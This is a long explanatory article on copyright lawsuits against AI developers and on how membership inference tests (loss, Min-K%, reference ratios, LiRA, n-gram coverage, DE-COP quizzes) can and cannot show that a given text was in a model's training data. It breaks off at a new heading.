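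Under Lemley and Cooper's rule, J.K. Rowling would have a strong argument that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of her first book. The 42% figure may understate her case, because the same model later produced so much of the novel from a short snippet. Kadrey would have almost no such argument based on these measurements, even though Meta trained on his book.

Most disputes would fall between these two authors, and the rule does not set a line between them. A programmer can easily extract a passage that comes out once in 200 attempts, but a casual user practically cannot. Only someone who has the book can supply a 50-token prompt from it, so a defendant can argue that the user did part of the copying. That argument is weaker when a song title is enough of a prompt, as it was in Munich. Companies that keep their weights private can also argue that their filters block long quotations, and a court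 would have to decide whether to judge the weights or the product built around them.

Some researchers consider the difficulty of extraction irrelevant. *The rare bug is an existential threat* (2025) quotes an earlier paper in which Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that any text a model can reproduce must already be in its weights, since a model is not "a magical portal" to somewhere else. This is hard to dispute as a description of the technology. The disagreement is over how likely a model must be to output a text before the law should treat the text's presence in the weights as a copy.

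### Why being in the training set does not make every output a copy

Copyright owners control derivative works, such as translations and film adaptations. In some of the first US lawsuits, the claimants argued that a model takes everything it produces from its training data, so every output is a derivative work of every item in that data. Under this theory, membership evidence would be decisive, because an author would only have to prove that the developer trained on their book.

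Under this theory, every output of a model infringes every copyrighted work the model was trained on. Courts rejected it because a derivative work has to contain some of the original's protected expression. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023), Judge William Orrick dismissed the claim of a group of visual artists who had conceded that Stable Diffusion's outputs were unlikely to closely match any particular training image. Three weeks later Judge Chhabria did the same in *Kadrey*, where the authors had also argued that the Llama models were themselves derivative works. He called that argument "nonsensical" because a language model is not a recasting or adaptation of the authors' books. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the claim because the authors had not pointed to any output that resembled their writing.

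These rulings leave open the argument that won in Munich. The judges rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on, but they did not decide whether a model that can reproduce a particular text contains a copy of it. Orrick later let the artists proceed with a revised complaint alleging that Stable Diffusion held their images in compressed form, but he decided only that the allegation was plausible enough to investigate.

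A claim about outputs therefore starts with a particular output and the prompt that produced it. The claimant then shows that the output shares enough protected expression with the work. Word-for-word copying is the clearest case, but not the only one. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York refused to dismiss a group of authors' output claims against OpenAI. He compared George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* with a detailed ChatGPT summary and thought a jury could find them substantially similar because the summary retold the plot and described the characters at length. He did not decide whether fair use would excuse the summary.

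Membership evidence can help to show that an output resembles a work because of copying, but it does not prove it. A model could produce a detailed summary of a famous novel from other people's summaries, even if the novel was also in its training data.

### Twenty million conversations

Judge Stein is also hearing the news publishers' claims against OpenAI, brought by *The New York Times*, the *Daily News*, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis. The *Times* sued in December 2023 and attached a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had "hacked" its products and needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results. The newspaper's lawyers answered that they had only used the product to look for evidence of copying.

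The publishers obtained a court order for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed, to find out what ordinary users receive. In its defence, OpenAI said in a brief filed on 23 October 2026 that its expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the sample, and that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes the brief.

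Twenty-four in 20 million is about one in 830,000. That rate supports OpenAI's argument that people do not use ChatGPT to read newspapers for free, which matters for the effect on the publishers' market. It is much weaker evidence about what the weights contain, because a model that had memorized thousands of *Times* articles would still be unlikely to output one when asked for help with a spreadsheet. A fairer rate would count only conversations in which someone asked about a story that one of these publishers had covered. Carlini objected to the figure of 109 copied images for the same reason. At the rate OpenAI reports, a billion conversations would contain 1,200 verbatim copies, not counting close paraphrases, which can also infringe.

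The publishers do not need to win this argument yet, because their motion for partial summary judgment covers only training. A newspaper can prove that OpenAI copied its archive to train a model without showing that ChatGPT ever reproduced a line of it. OpenAI mainly argues that training was a transformative use, as the judges found in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. It also tries to distinguish the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross, and it disputes who owns and who registered millions of the articles.

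OpenAI also says that it obtained articles from Common Crawl, applied a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains and did not get around paywalls. It denies fine-tuning GPT-3, one of its earlier models, on an archive of *Times* articles that researchers use. A good membership test might help to check these factual claims. But a positive result would not necessarily prove OpenAI wrong, because a blocklist of domains would not catch an article that another website had republished.

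The judge had not ruled on the motion when OpenAI filed its brief. Authors Alliance described the combined lawsuits as still pending in November 2026.

### Training or retrieval

In its brief, OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing training with web browsing, the separate feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current news. The difference affects both the law and the evidence. A company that trained on an article copied it months or years ago and may have an exception or a fair use defence for doing so. If the chatbot instead fetched the article while answering, the company made a new copy for a user who wanted to know what the article reported.

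If the article appeared before the model's training ended, its date cannot show whether the chatbot reproduced it from training or retrieved it from the web. The claimant can then repeat the prompt with web access switched off, which is simple with a downloaded model and often possible with a commercial one. The publisher's web server may also have recorded a visit from the company's software at about the time of the answer. Neither check works well if the claimant has only a saved answer, with no record of when or how it was obtained.

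A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, had roughly that problem when it sued Google. *Like Company v. Google Ireland* is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. One of the company's websites, which carries news about Lake Balaton and earns money from advertising, reported on 21 July 2023 that the Hungarian singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an unknown user later asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarise the article, and that its answer included details the article did not mention. Gemini described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt.

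Like Company claimed that Google had used its articles both to train Gemini's models and to answer users. It relied on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers, rather than on copyright. That right covers reproducing their publications online and making them available to the public. The court in Budapest sent four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

Commentators had doubted the factual basis of the training questions from the start. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the connection between those questions and the facts "spurious at best", and the European Copyright Society found the reference "factually murky". Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide, agreed with them on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he concluded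 that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that the publishers' right would not apply anyway, because training would not be an "online use" of a press publication. Since the Court does not answer hypothetical questions, he advised it to reject both training questions.

He was willing to presume that Gemini had used the articles to answer users. The difference is understandable, because Gemini normally answers questions about the news by fetching articles from the web, according to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court's press release in Spanish. This user had also asked about a named article on a named website. Like Company had no comparable evidence connecting the article with training. Google trained its models on an enormous amount of web text, but this does not show that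 it used a particular story from a small Hungarian website.

Gemini's answer would have been poor evidence of either. The user's question already mentioned the singer, the dolphins and the lake, so Gemini could have got those right without encountering the article, and the details it added were wrong. Szpunar's presumption rests instead on how the product works and what the user asked for. A claimant who wants to prove training needs something in place of that presumption, such as a record of the training files or a reliable membership test.

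### What Szpunar says about training

Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical but discussed them at length for completeness. He warned that he may refine some of his views on them in later cases.

He found that training a language model on protected works involves reproducing them. He examined the stages before training, training itself and the trained model separately, much as the U.S. Copyright Office does. He also asked whether EU law can protect a work against training outside the EU. Getty had lost its main claim in London over a similar question of territory.

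Szpunar applied the exception for text and data mining, in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, to most of the reproductions. The directive defines such mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations. The exception lets people copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right. Szpunar concluded that it generally covers training. He also found that the three-step test, which limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner, did not call for a narrower reading.

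KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) explains that, as he interprets the two conditions, a developer does not have lawful access if it takes works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or gets around technical protection. On that reading, Anthropic's downloads from LibGen would fall outside the exception even if the company had used every file for training.

Owners of online content can opt out in a machine-readable form, usually through robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that automated crawlers should leave alone. Szpunar also accepts Google's opt-out signal, and he thinks a sentence in a website's terms of use might be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

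The opt-out gives membership evidence more legal weight in the EU than it has had in the US cases. If a publisher opted out in January and a developer copied its March article for training, the exception does not apply, and proof that the article was in the training set becomes a central part of the claim. The publisher still has to show that the developer took the text from a place where the opt-out applied. Szpunar suggests that publishers use the summary of training content, which the EU's AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models, to check whether a developer has respected an opt-out. Under the European Commission's template, the summary names the largest domains that the developer scraped. This list might omit a small website, and it does not identify individual articles.

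The Munich court had read the same exception more narrowly in one respect. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that, under the ruling, the exception may cover training as long as the model does not memorize protected works. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court also refused to apply it to the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The judges accepted that a developer needs copies to analyse texts, but a song that a finished model can reproduce is no longer needed for analysis. Under that rule, a German claimant has to prove memorization as well as membership to overcome the exception.

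### When a retrieved article infringes

Szpunar advised the Court to focus on Gemini's answers. He considers the retrieval of an article an online use, so the publishers' right applies, but it protects only the article's expression, and anyone may repeat the facts. In his view, a chatbot's reuse becomes a relevant reproduction if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or a block on scraping, or if the answer copies the article's expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original.

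If such answers appear systematically, the company also makes the article available to the public. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible when this kind of use is part of its business model or when it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. He rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to their use in chatbots. He also thought that Like Company's only example, a summary with many things that the article did not contain, probably did not infringe.

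The opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, which is deliberating and has not announced a date for its ruling. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court had pointed to this case as the one that would clarify how EU law applies to training. If the judges follow Szpunar and reject the training questions, the appeal court in Munich will have to decide about the lyrics without their guidance or send them its own question. That question would not be hypothetical in GEMA's case, because OpenAI has not disputed training on the songs.

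## Deciding what the test is about: one text or any version of it

OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on GEMA's songs. When a developer does dispute training on a work, the claimant may need a membership test, and has to decide before running it what it should detect. A test scores one string, a particular sequence of words and punctuation marks, but the work that copyright protects can exist as many different strings.

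Suppose a newspaper publishes an investigation. A partner paper reprints it under a new headline and cuts the last two paragraphs. A content-scraping website copies it and changes a few words. A blogger quotes half of it. All four texts contain the newspaper's work or a large part of it, but compared token by token, they are four different strings. The developer may have trained on the blogger's page without ever collecting the newspaper's.

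### How many versions a training set holds

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) counts how often sentences from six classic novels occur in the published training data of two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in OLMo-2's data and about ten times in Pythia's. A 140-word paragraph typically appeared zero times, although the data certainly held many copies of the novels. The copies differ in a curly quotation mark or the place of a line break, and a longer passage has more places where they can differ. A perfect test for one exact paragraph could therefore come back negative for a book that the developer had used many times.

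News has the same problem because newspapers reprint each other's stories. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that near-duplicates made up 13.63% of RealNews, a collection of news articles, but only 3.04% of C4, a general collection of web pages. C4 contained one group of 250,933 near-identical pages. The *New York Times* alleges in its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that Common Crawl holds at least 16 million unique records of its content and more than 66 million records in total, or about four for each unique one.

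Training a model on near-duplicates of a text can make the text itself easier to detect. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) added invented 100-token passages and altered copies of each to the training data of four small models. They compared how much the altered copies and exact repeats helped in detecting the original. A copy with ten tokens replaced had 60% to 65% of the effect of an exact repeat, so two such copies had more effect than one exact repeat. Copies with half their tokens replaced had 13% to 19% of the effect. It made little difference whether the replacement words preserved the meaning.

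### Four situations

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how badly this can distort a test's results. They call a text's near-duplicates its family. In the river example, the developer may have trained on only the newspaper's own page, only other versions, both, or neither.

Researchers usually calibrate a test by comparing the first of these situations with the last. They score texts that were not in the training data and resemble nothing in it, then choose a cutoff that few of those texts exceed. The cutoff limits false positives only for texts of that kind. If the developer trained on the partner paper's reprint, the newspaper's own page is still a non-member, but nobody has checked how such a page would score.

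To check, Liu and colleagues took 200 articles with naturally occurring near-duplicates in CC-News, a collection of online news, and 100 articles without any. They trained 128 versions of Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on small collections of news. Half of the versions received the near-duplicates, and each version received a random selection of the exact articles. They removed identical copies, so every near-duplicate differed from its article in at least some words.

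The researchers set the test to flag 1% of articles absent from the training data when no near-duplicates were present. When the training data did contain near-duplicates, the test flagged 99.7% of the absent articles. A flag had been about 62 times as likely for an article in the training data as for one outside it, but with near-duplicates present it was equally likely for both, so it no longer gave any information about whether the exact article was in the training data. Only 1.2% of the articles without near-duplicates produced false positives, even at a cutoff meant to allow 5%.

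The 99.7% figure depends on a separate cutoff for each article. A single cutoff for all articles, still set for a 1% error rate, flagged 61%. Four other published ways of scoring a text, set for 5%, flagged between 58% and 97%. The lowest result at the 5% setting was 37%, for a different model, Qwen3.5-2B, and a lighter kind of training that leaves most of the weights unchanged. The error rate varied widely, but in each of these tests it was at least seven times the rate the cutoff was set for.

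The researchers found the same effect outside news in a second experiment, where they trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia passages from the WikiText-103 collection. The test was again set for a 1% false-positive rate, but the actual rate rose from 1.4% to 81% when near-duplicates were present.

Developers often remove near-duplicates before training, but this does not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues deleted the closest ones and retrained the model. Their test was set to flag 5% of absent articles, but it still flagged 92% to 99% of those whose looser near-duplicates had survived. The filter compared five-token sequences. It divided the number of sequences that two texts share by the number that occur in either, and removed a text if the result was 0.8 or more. A passage of 256 tokens contains 252 such sequences, and changing one token breaks up to five of them. Six changes spread through the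 passage lower the result to about 0.79, so the filter keeps the altered copy.

### What a test can still detect

The same scores are very good evidence of something less specific. The table gives the AUC for three comparisons on CC-News.

| What differs between the two groups of models | What is the same | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The exact article is in or out | No near-duplicates | 0.87 |
| Near-duplicates are in or out | The exact article is out | 0.98 |
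| The exact article is in or out | Near-duplicates are in | 0.75 |

The test could detect almost perfectly whether a model had trained on some version of an article. It could also detect, less accurately, whether the exact article was in the training data too. An investigator who knew every near-duplicate could use this weaker signal by training comparison models on all of them. With the false positive rate set at 1%, this method flagged 64% of the articles that were in the experiment's training data and about 2% of those that were not.

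Hardly any investigator could include all of an article's near-duplicates in the comparison models, because that means finding every reprint, mirror and scraped copy on the web. When the comparison models included only one of an article's eight near-duplicates, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate had an actual rate of 70%. The rate was 19% with two near-duplicates and 6% with four.

An investigator could instead raise the cutoff until near-duplicates alone no longer pushed a text's score above it. When Liu and colleagues did this, the worst false-positive rate fell from 88% to 5%, but the test then missed every article that was in the training data without near-duplicates. At the old cutoff it had caught 34% of them.

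### The real false-positive rate

Whoever uses a test rarely knows whether a particular text has near-duplicates in the training data. Liu and colleagues therefore give a formula that averages over both cases. If π is the share of absent texts that have near-duplicates in the training data, then:

real false-positive rate = (1 − π) × (rate without near-duplicates) + π × (rate with near-duplicates)

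Suppose π is 20%, so that of 1,000 articles the developer did not use, 200 have near-duplicates in the training data and 800 do not. The test wrongly flags 1% of the 800, which is 8, and 99.7% of the 200, which is about 199. The total is 207 false positives, a rate of 20.7%, from a test that someone would describe in court as having a 1% error rate.

| Share of absent texts with near-duplicates in training | Real false-positive rate |
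|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 20.7% |
| 50% | 50.4% |

At a rate of 99.7%, the result is never more than one percentage point above the share. Making the test stricter for texts without near-duplicates would therefore achieve almost nothing. At the single cutoff's rate of 61%, a share of 20% gives a real rate of 13%.

The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement, but it is plausible for web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, reports that the developers first deleted identical copies and then removed 24% of the remaining 12.7 billion documents as near-duplicates. The model did not train on those three billion or so documents, but it presumably trained on a close relative of most of them, so deduplication produces the kind of text on which the test gives wrong answers.

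An average over the whole web may also be the wrong figure for a particular claimant. A news agency story that hundreds of papers carried will almost always have a near-duplicate in a large training set, so a positive result for one paper's version shows almost nothing about whether that version was used. An essay that appeared once, on a personal site that nobody quotes, is much closer to the 1% case.

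None of these percentages carries over directly to a commercial chatbot. Liu and colleagues worked with fine-tuned models, which are first trained on a huge collection and then trained further on a small one. A single article influences a model much more in a collection of several thousand passages than among billions of documents. Nik Khah found that a simple test reached an AUC of only 0.60 on ordinary sentences from novels in a model's main training data, and did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies than on those with fewer than ten. The test reached 0.83 on famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies, though fame may explain part of that score.

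This makes the near-duplicate problem harder to avoid in large models, though its exact size is unknown. Tests of the main training data, when they work at all, seem to work best on texts that occur many times, and a text that occurs a thousand times will almost always occur in several versions. Shilov and colleagues searched a large public training set from which the developers had already removed duplicate documents. They found that a passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 that differed in about a tenth of their tokens.

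### When the mistake matters in court

If the developer in the river example trained only on the parasitic website's copy, a positive result for the newspaper's own page would be a false positive in the experiment. That error would not matter to the newspaper's lawyer, because the developer still copied the newspaper's work. EU law expressly covers "direct or indirect" reproduction, and in the US a work keeps its protection even if the defendant took it from someone else's unauthorized copy.

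The *New York Times* and OpenAI have already argued about whether the source of a copy matters. In a statement on the newspaper's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the articles its models had reproduced appeared to be years old and to have spread across many other websites. A spokesperson for the newspaper later told the news site Futurism that it did not matter whether AI companies scraped its articles themselves or "turn to a third-party infringer". On the narrow issue of whether OpenAI copied the articles, the newspaper has the stronger argument, because OpenAI still trained on the text even if it came from other websites.

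Liu and colleagues conclude that a positive score is invalid proof of an individual copyright or licensing claim. This is right for claims that depend on which copy the developer used, but it goes too far for copyright. A claimant who says only that the developer reproduced the article needs evidence about the family, but does not need to show which copy it used.

One such claim, made in *Bartz*, is that the copy came from an unlawful source. A membership test cannot show this. Alsup wrote in the fair use order that buying a book later would not absolve Anthropic of having taken it earlier, though it might affect the damages (quoted in Sookman, 2025). The settlement class covers only books in "the versions of LibGen or PiLiMi downloaded by Anthropic", according to the *Anthropic motion for final approval* (2026). The libraries' catalogues could show which edition of a book Anthropic had taken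 because, as the law firm Benesch points out, an ISBN generally belongs to one edition.

Ownership can also depend on the version. Many regional newspapers print stories bought from an agency such as the Associated Press. When a newspaper gets a positive result on one of these stories, the agency may own the copyright and may have given the developer permission. OpenAI's statement lists the Associated Press among its partners. The newspaper would need to test articles by its own reporters, after checking that no other site had carried them under a different arrangement.

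The publisher of an annotated edition of *Pride and Prejudice* owns the notes but not the novel. A positive result for a page containing both probably reflects Austen's text, which appears dozens of times in many training sets. The publisher should score the notes alone, because they have no near-duplicates unless someone has copied the edition. A few short notes may be too little text for a reliable score, however.

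A version may also contain only part of the work. The *Times* complaint includes a ChatGPT answer that reproduces the opening of Pete Wells's 2012 review of Guy Fieri's Times Square restaurant. The complaint describes the review as a viral sensation, and people quote the beginning of a viral article more often than the rest. If a test flags only the first paragraph, the developer may have trained on blog posts that quote it and never on the full review. Whether it trained on the excerpt or the full review affects how much of the work it took, which matters for both substantial similarity and fair use.

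The claimant can reduce this uncertainty by testing passages from throughout the work, particularly dull ones that nobody would quote. Nik Khah skipped the first and last tenth of every novel for a similar reason. A first attempt that used opening lines had reached an AUC of 0.90, because those lines are among the most quoted sentences in English.

The most serious mistake arises when two texts resemble each other because both come from a third. If two newspapers print the same press release with light editing, their articles are near-duplicates, although neither newspaper copied the other. A model trained on one article will probably give a high score to the other. The second newspaper cannot claim on that basis that the developer copied its work from a mirror site, because the shared sentences came from the press release. Automatically generated pages, such as sports results, may also resemble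 each other only because they share a template. According to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, such pages accounted for most of the few duplicates in a collection of Wikipedia text. Before relying on a positive result, a claimant should remove any wording that came from elsewhere and test what is left.

### Stating the claim before running the test

Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a test state whether the claim is about one exact text or any version of it. For a claim about an exact text, they want separate error rates for all four situations. An investigator who cannot rule out near-duplicates should give no verdict on the exact text, but can still report that the model trained on some version. Proof that it trained on the exact copy then has to come from the training files, access logs or a signed record of the training data.

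*Range Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes a test for the broader claim that some version of a text was in the training data. The investigator chooses a text, a way of measuring distance from it and a maximum distance, and the test estimates whether any item in the training data falls within that range. The method suits a claimant who wants to detect any reprint of an article, but there is no standard in copyright law for choosing the maximum distance. A range wide enough to include an abridged reprint may also include a rival's report based on the same press release.

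Even a family test mostly detects shared wording. When Liu and colleagues replaced the natural near-duplicates with paraphrases that shared almost no five-token sequences with the original, the false-positive rate fell to 10%, compared with the 5% the test was set to allow. This dependence on wording also causes misses. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* found that tests weaken when the developer trained on a paraphrase, which would include the rewritten headnotes in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*.

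## Choosing and running a membership test

Once a claimant has decided what to claim about a text, their choice of test depends mostly on how much of the model they can examine.

Some developers, such as Meta, publish their models' weights, so a tester can compute the probability of every token. Others sell access through a programming interface that returns some probabilities along with the answer. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 15 tests, uses the term grey-box access when the tester can see token probabilities but not the weights. Many products return only text.

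Model interfaces often return less information than a tester needs. If an interface lists only the twenty most likely tokens at each position, the tester cannot see the probability of an unusual word ranked lower, and some tests rely on those words.

### Average loss

Suppose a short story contains the sentence "The heron stole my uncle's sandwich during the second sermon", and each of its ten words is one token. The target model, which is the one under suspicion, trained on the story. The reference model is the same except that it did not train on the story. The table gives invented probabilities for each word and their natural logarithms. A logarithm of 0 means the model gave the word a probability of 100%, and a more negative logarithm means a lower probability.

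| Word | Target model | Logarithm | Reference model | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 10% | −2.30 | 10% | −2.30 |
| heron | 0.2% | −6.21 | 0.1% | −6.91 |
| stole | 2% | −3.91 | 0.5% | −5.30 |
| my | 5% | −3.00 | 2% | −3.91 |
| uncle's | 5% | −3.00 | 2% | −3.91 |
| sandwich | 10% | −2.30 | 5% | −3.00 |
| during | 5% | −3.00 | 2% | −3.91 |
| the | 50% | −0.69 | 50% | −0.69 |
| second | 2% | −3.91 | 0.5% | −5.30 |
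| sermon | 1% | −4.61 | 0.2% | −6.21 |
| Total | | −32.93 | | −41.44 |

The simplest test averages the logarithms from the target model:

average log-probability = (sum of the logarithms) ÷ (number of tokens) = −32.93 ÷ 10 = −3.29

Researchers usually report this number without the minus sign and call it the loss. They treat a loss below some cutoff as evidence of membership.

Now suppose a plumbing firm writes a letter that never goes online and ends with "Please do not hesitate to contact us with any questions." The target model did not train on this letter, but it trained on thousands with similar endings. It might give the ten words probabilities of 5%, 10%, 90%, 50%, 99%, 50%, 50%, 20%, 50% and 80%. The average log-probability is then −1.00, so the plumber's sentence looks much more like training data than the heron sentence.

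### Min-K%

Min-K%, introduced in 2023, ignores the easy words. It averages only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, on the theory that a model rarely expects an odd word unless it has met the text before. With K at 20, the test uses two of the ten words in each sentence:

heron sentence: (−6.21 − 4.61) ÷ 2 = −5.41

plumber's sentence: (−3.00 − 2.30) ÷ 2 = −2.65

The test still ranks the plumber's sentence higher, because even its least expected words, "Please" and "do", are ordinary. Min-K% helps more with a text that mixes stock phrases with a few surprising words.

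In *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), Min-K% separated old bestsellers from books published in 2023 or later with an average AUC of 0.84. Scores fell when Shi and colleagues later used comparison texts that were much more alike, matched by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date. Min-K% averaged 0.66, and the best of their 15 tests reached only 0.68. That test divides the loss by the text's size after compression by a standard program, which partly corrects for repetitive writing.

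Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, also matched documents by how predictable they were before training, and Min-K% dropped to 0.53. The test could then detect almost nothing, which suggests that much of its earlier success came from differences in how predictable the old and new texts were.

The variant Min-K%++ adjusts each log-probability for the average and spread of the model's predictions at that position. It did worse than Min-K% in Shi and colleagues' experiments (0.56 against 0.66) and slightly better in Banaei and colleagues' (0.56 against 0.53). A claimant who runs both tests and reports only the higher score will make the evidence look stronger than it is, so it is better to choose the test before seeing any results.

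### The reference ratio

The plumber's sentence misleads the other two tests because it is predictable to any model. The reference ratio corrects for this by subtracting the reference model's average log-probability from the target's:

heron sentence: −3.29 − (−4.14) = 0.85

plumber's sentence: −1.00 − (−1.00) = 0

The reference model also gives the plumber's wording a high probability, so the difference between the two models' scores is close to zero. For the heron sentence, the difference of 0.85 means that the target model gave each word, on average, about 2.3 times as much probability as the reference model did.

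Real differences are usually far smaller than this. Banaei and colleagues reran the last 50 billion tokens of basic training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and inserted 7,814 documents of their own. They had paired documents of similar length, source and difficulty, and a coin toss decided which one of each pair went in. They used the developer's original run as the reference, which had the same data in the same order apart from the replaced passages. Adding a new document a single time raised its average log-probability by 0.022, which makes each token about 2% more probable.

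The same experiment shows how much depends on the reference model.

| Reference model | AUC of the ratio |
|---|---|
| The same run without the inserted documents | 0.77 |
| A run with the same recipe and data, in a different order | 0.75 |
| The public version of the model from before this stage | 0.60 |

Even with the first reference, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of the left-out documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. When the researchers gave both models the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. A claimant testing a finished product therefore gets weaker evidence.

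Repetition makes detection much easier. For scientific papers inserted once, the same kind of cutoff, set for those papers alone, caught about 6%. For papers inserted eight times, it caught 79%, though this is only a rough estimate because it comes from about 100 pairs.

The ratio also rises when the target model trained on similar documents. About 90% of the inserted text consisted of scientific papers from arXiv. The ratio rose by 0.042 per token for arXiv papers that were in neither training run, and inserting a paper added only another 0.023. Someone who compared a physicist's paper with Wikipedia pages could mistake the 0.042 increase for proof that the developer used that paper.

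### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single reference model does not show how much the score would vary from one training run to the next. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) estimates this variation by training many reference models, some with the text and some without it. The tester scores the text under each model, then fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained on it and another to the rest. The result is the height of the first curve at the target model's score, divided by the height of the second at the same point.

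Suppose the scores for the heron sentence centre on −3.30 in models that trained on it and −4.10 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.40 in both groups. The target's score of −3.29 would then be about eight times as probable if it had trained on the sentence as if it had not.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes this as the online version of the method. The offline version takes less computation because it uses only models that did not train on the text. In the example, about 2% of those models would score as high as the target, so the tester would flag the sentence at a 5% false-positive rate but not at 1%. Banaei and colleagues point out that offline LiRA ranks documents exactly as the reference ratio does when it uses one reference model and assumes the same spread for every text.

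In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA at an unusual scale, training more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights and using 128 reference models for each attack. When they trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 barely raised the AUC. Training one model on half as many documents, twice each, raised it from 0.62 to 0.74.

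Nobody outside a commercial chatbot's developer can run LiRA properly against it, because that would require training many models of similar size on data the developer has not published, and each would be very expensive to train. Even for an open model, Hayes and colleagues had to work with models much smaller than the ones people use.

### Counting repeated phrases

When a chatbot returns only text, the tester can ask it to continue a passage and compare the result with the original. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give the model the first half of a text and collect 50 or 100 continuations. They then measure how much of the hidden second half each continuation reproduces:

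coverage = (hidden words inside a shared run of at least L words) ÷ (all hidden words)

For the heron sentence, the hidden half is "sandwich during the second sermon". If L is 3 and the model writes "sandwich during the sermon", the run "sandwich during the" counts and the lone "sermon" does not, so the coverage is three words out of five, or 60%. The researchers usually keep the highest score from all attempts, because a model is unlikely to reproduce unfamiliar text by chance.

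This assumption fails for the plumber's letter. With the probabilities given earlier, the model has a 2% chance of completing "Please do not hesitate to" with exactly the plumber's next five words. In 50 attempts, it has about a 64% chance of matching them at least once, which gives the letter a perfect score. The model did train on the heron sentence, but its chance of an exact match in a single attempt is about one in two million. The tester also has to switch off web search.

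Hallinan and colleagues' test reached an AUC of 0.83 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, when the members were Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and the non-members were new articles from after March 2024. When the researchers instead compared old and recent versions of the same articles, the AUC fell to 0.55. The test may have mostly been detecting differences in topic and date in the first comparison. But an edited article may also keep much of its old wording, which makes the two versions hard to tell apart even for a good test. Hallinan and colleagues think that newer models may be more resistant to such tests.

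### Multiple-choice quizzes

Duarte and colleagues' DE-COP method also works with text alone. The tester has another model write three paraphrases of a passage from a book. The target model must then pick the real passage from the four options. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Models tend to pick certain answer letters more often than others, so the tester repeats the multiple-choice question for each passage with its four options in all 24 possible orders. Thirty passages from a book produce 720 answers, and the book's score is the share that are correct. The tester compares that score with the scores of books published too late for the model to have trained on them.

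In Duarte and colleagues' 2024 experiments, ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 picked the real passage from older, mostly bestselling books more than 70% of the time. On five other models, the method separated old books from new ones with an average AUC of 0.92. Ten people who took the same quiz got 34% right and did better on the recent books, so the paraphrases of the older books were probably not easier to spot. Duarte and colleagues warned that quotations of bestsellers on the web may have raised the scores. The choice of paraphraser also matters, since Claude's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.88 when ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases instead of an earlier Claude model.

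DE-COP has performed poorly outside famous books. Hallinan and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.43 to 0.56 for it on several sets of Wikipedia articles and on the instruction data for a family of open models. On novels with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, its AUCs were 0.68 to 0.85. A related quiz averaged 0.49 in Shi and colleagues' comparison, which is no better than guessing.

### The O'Reilly books

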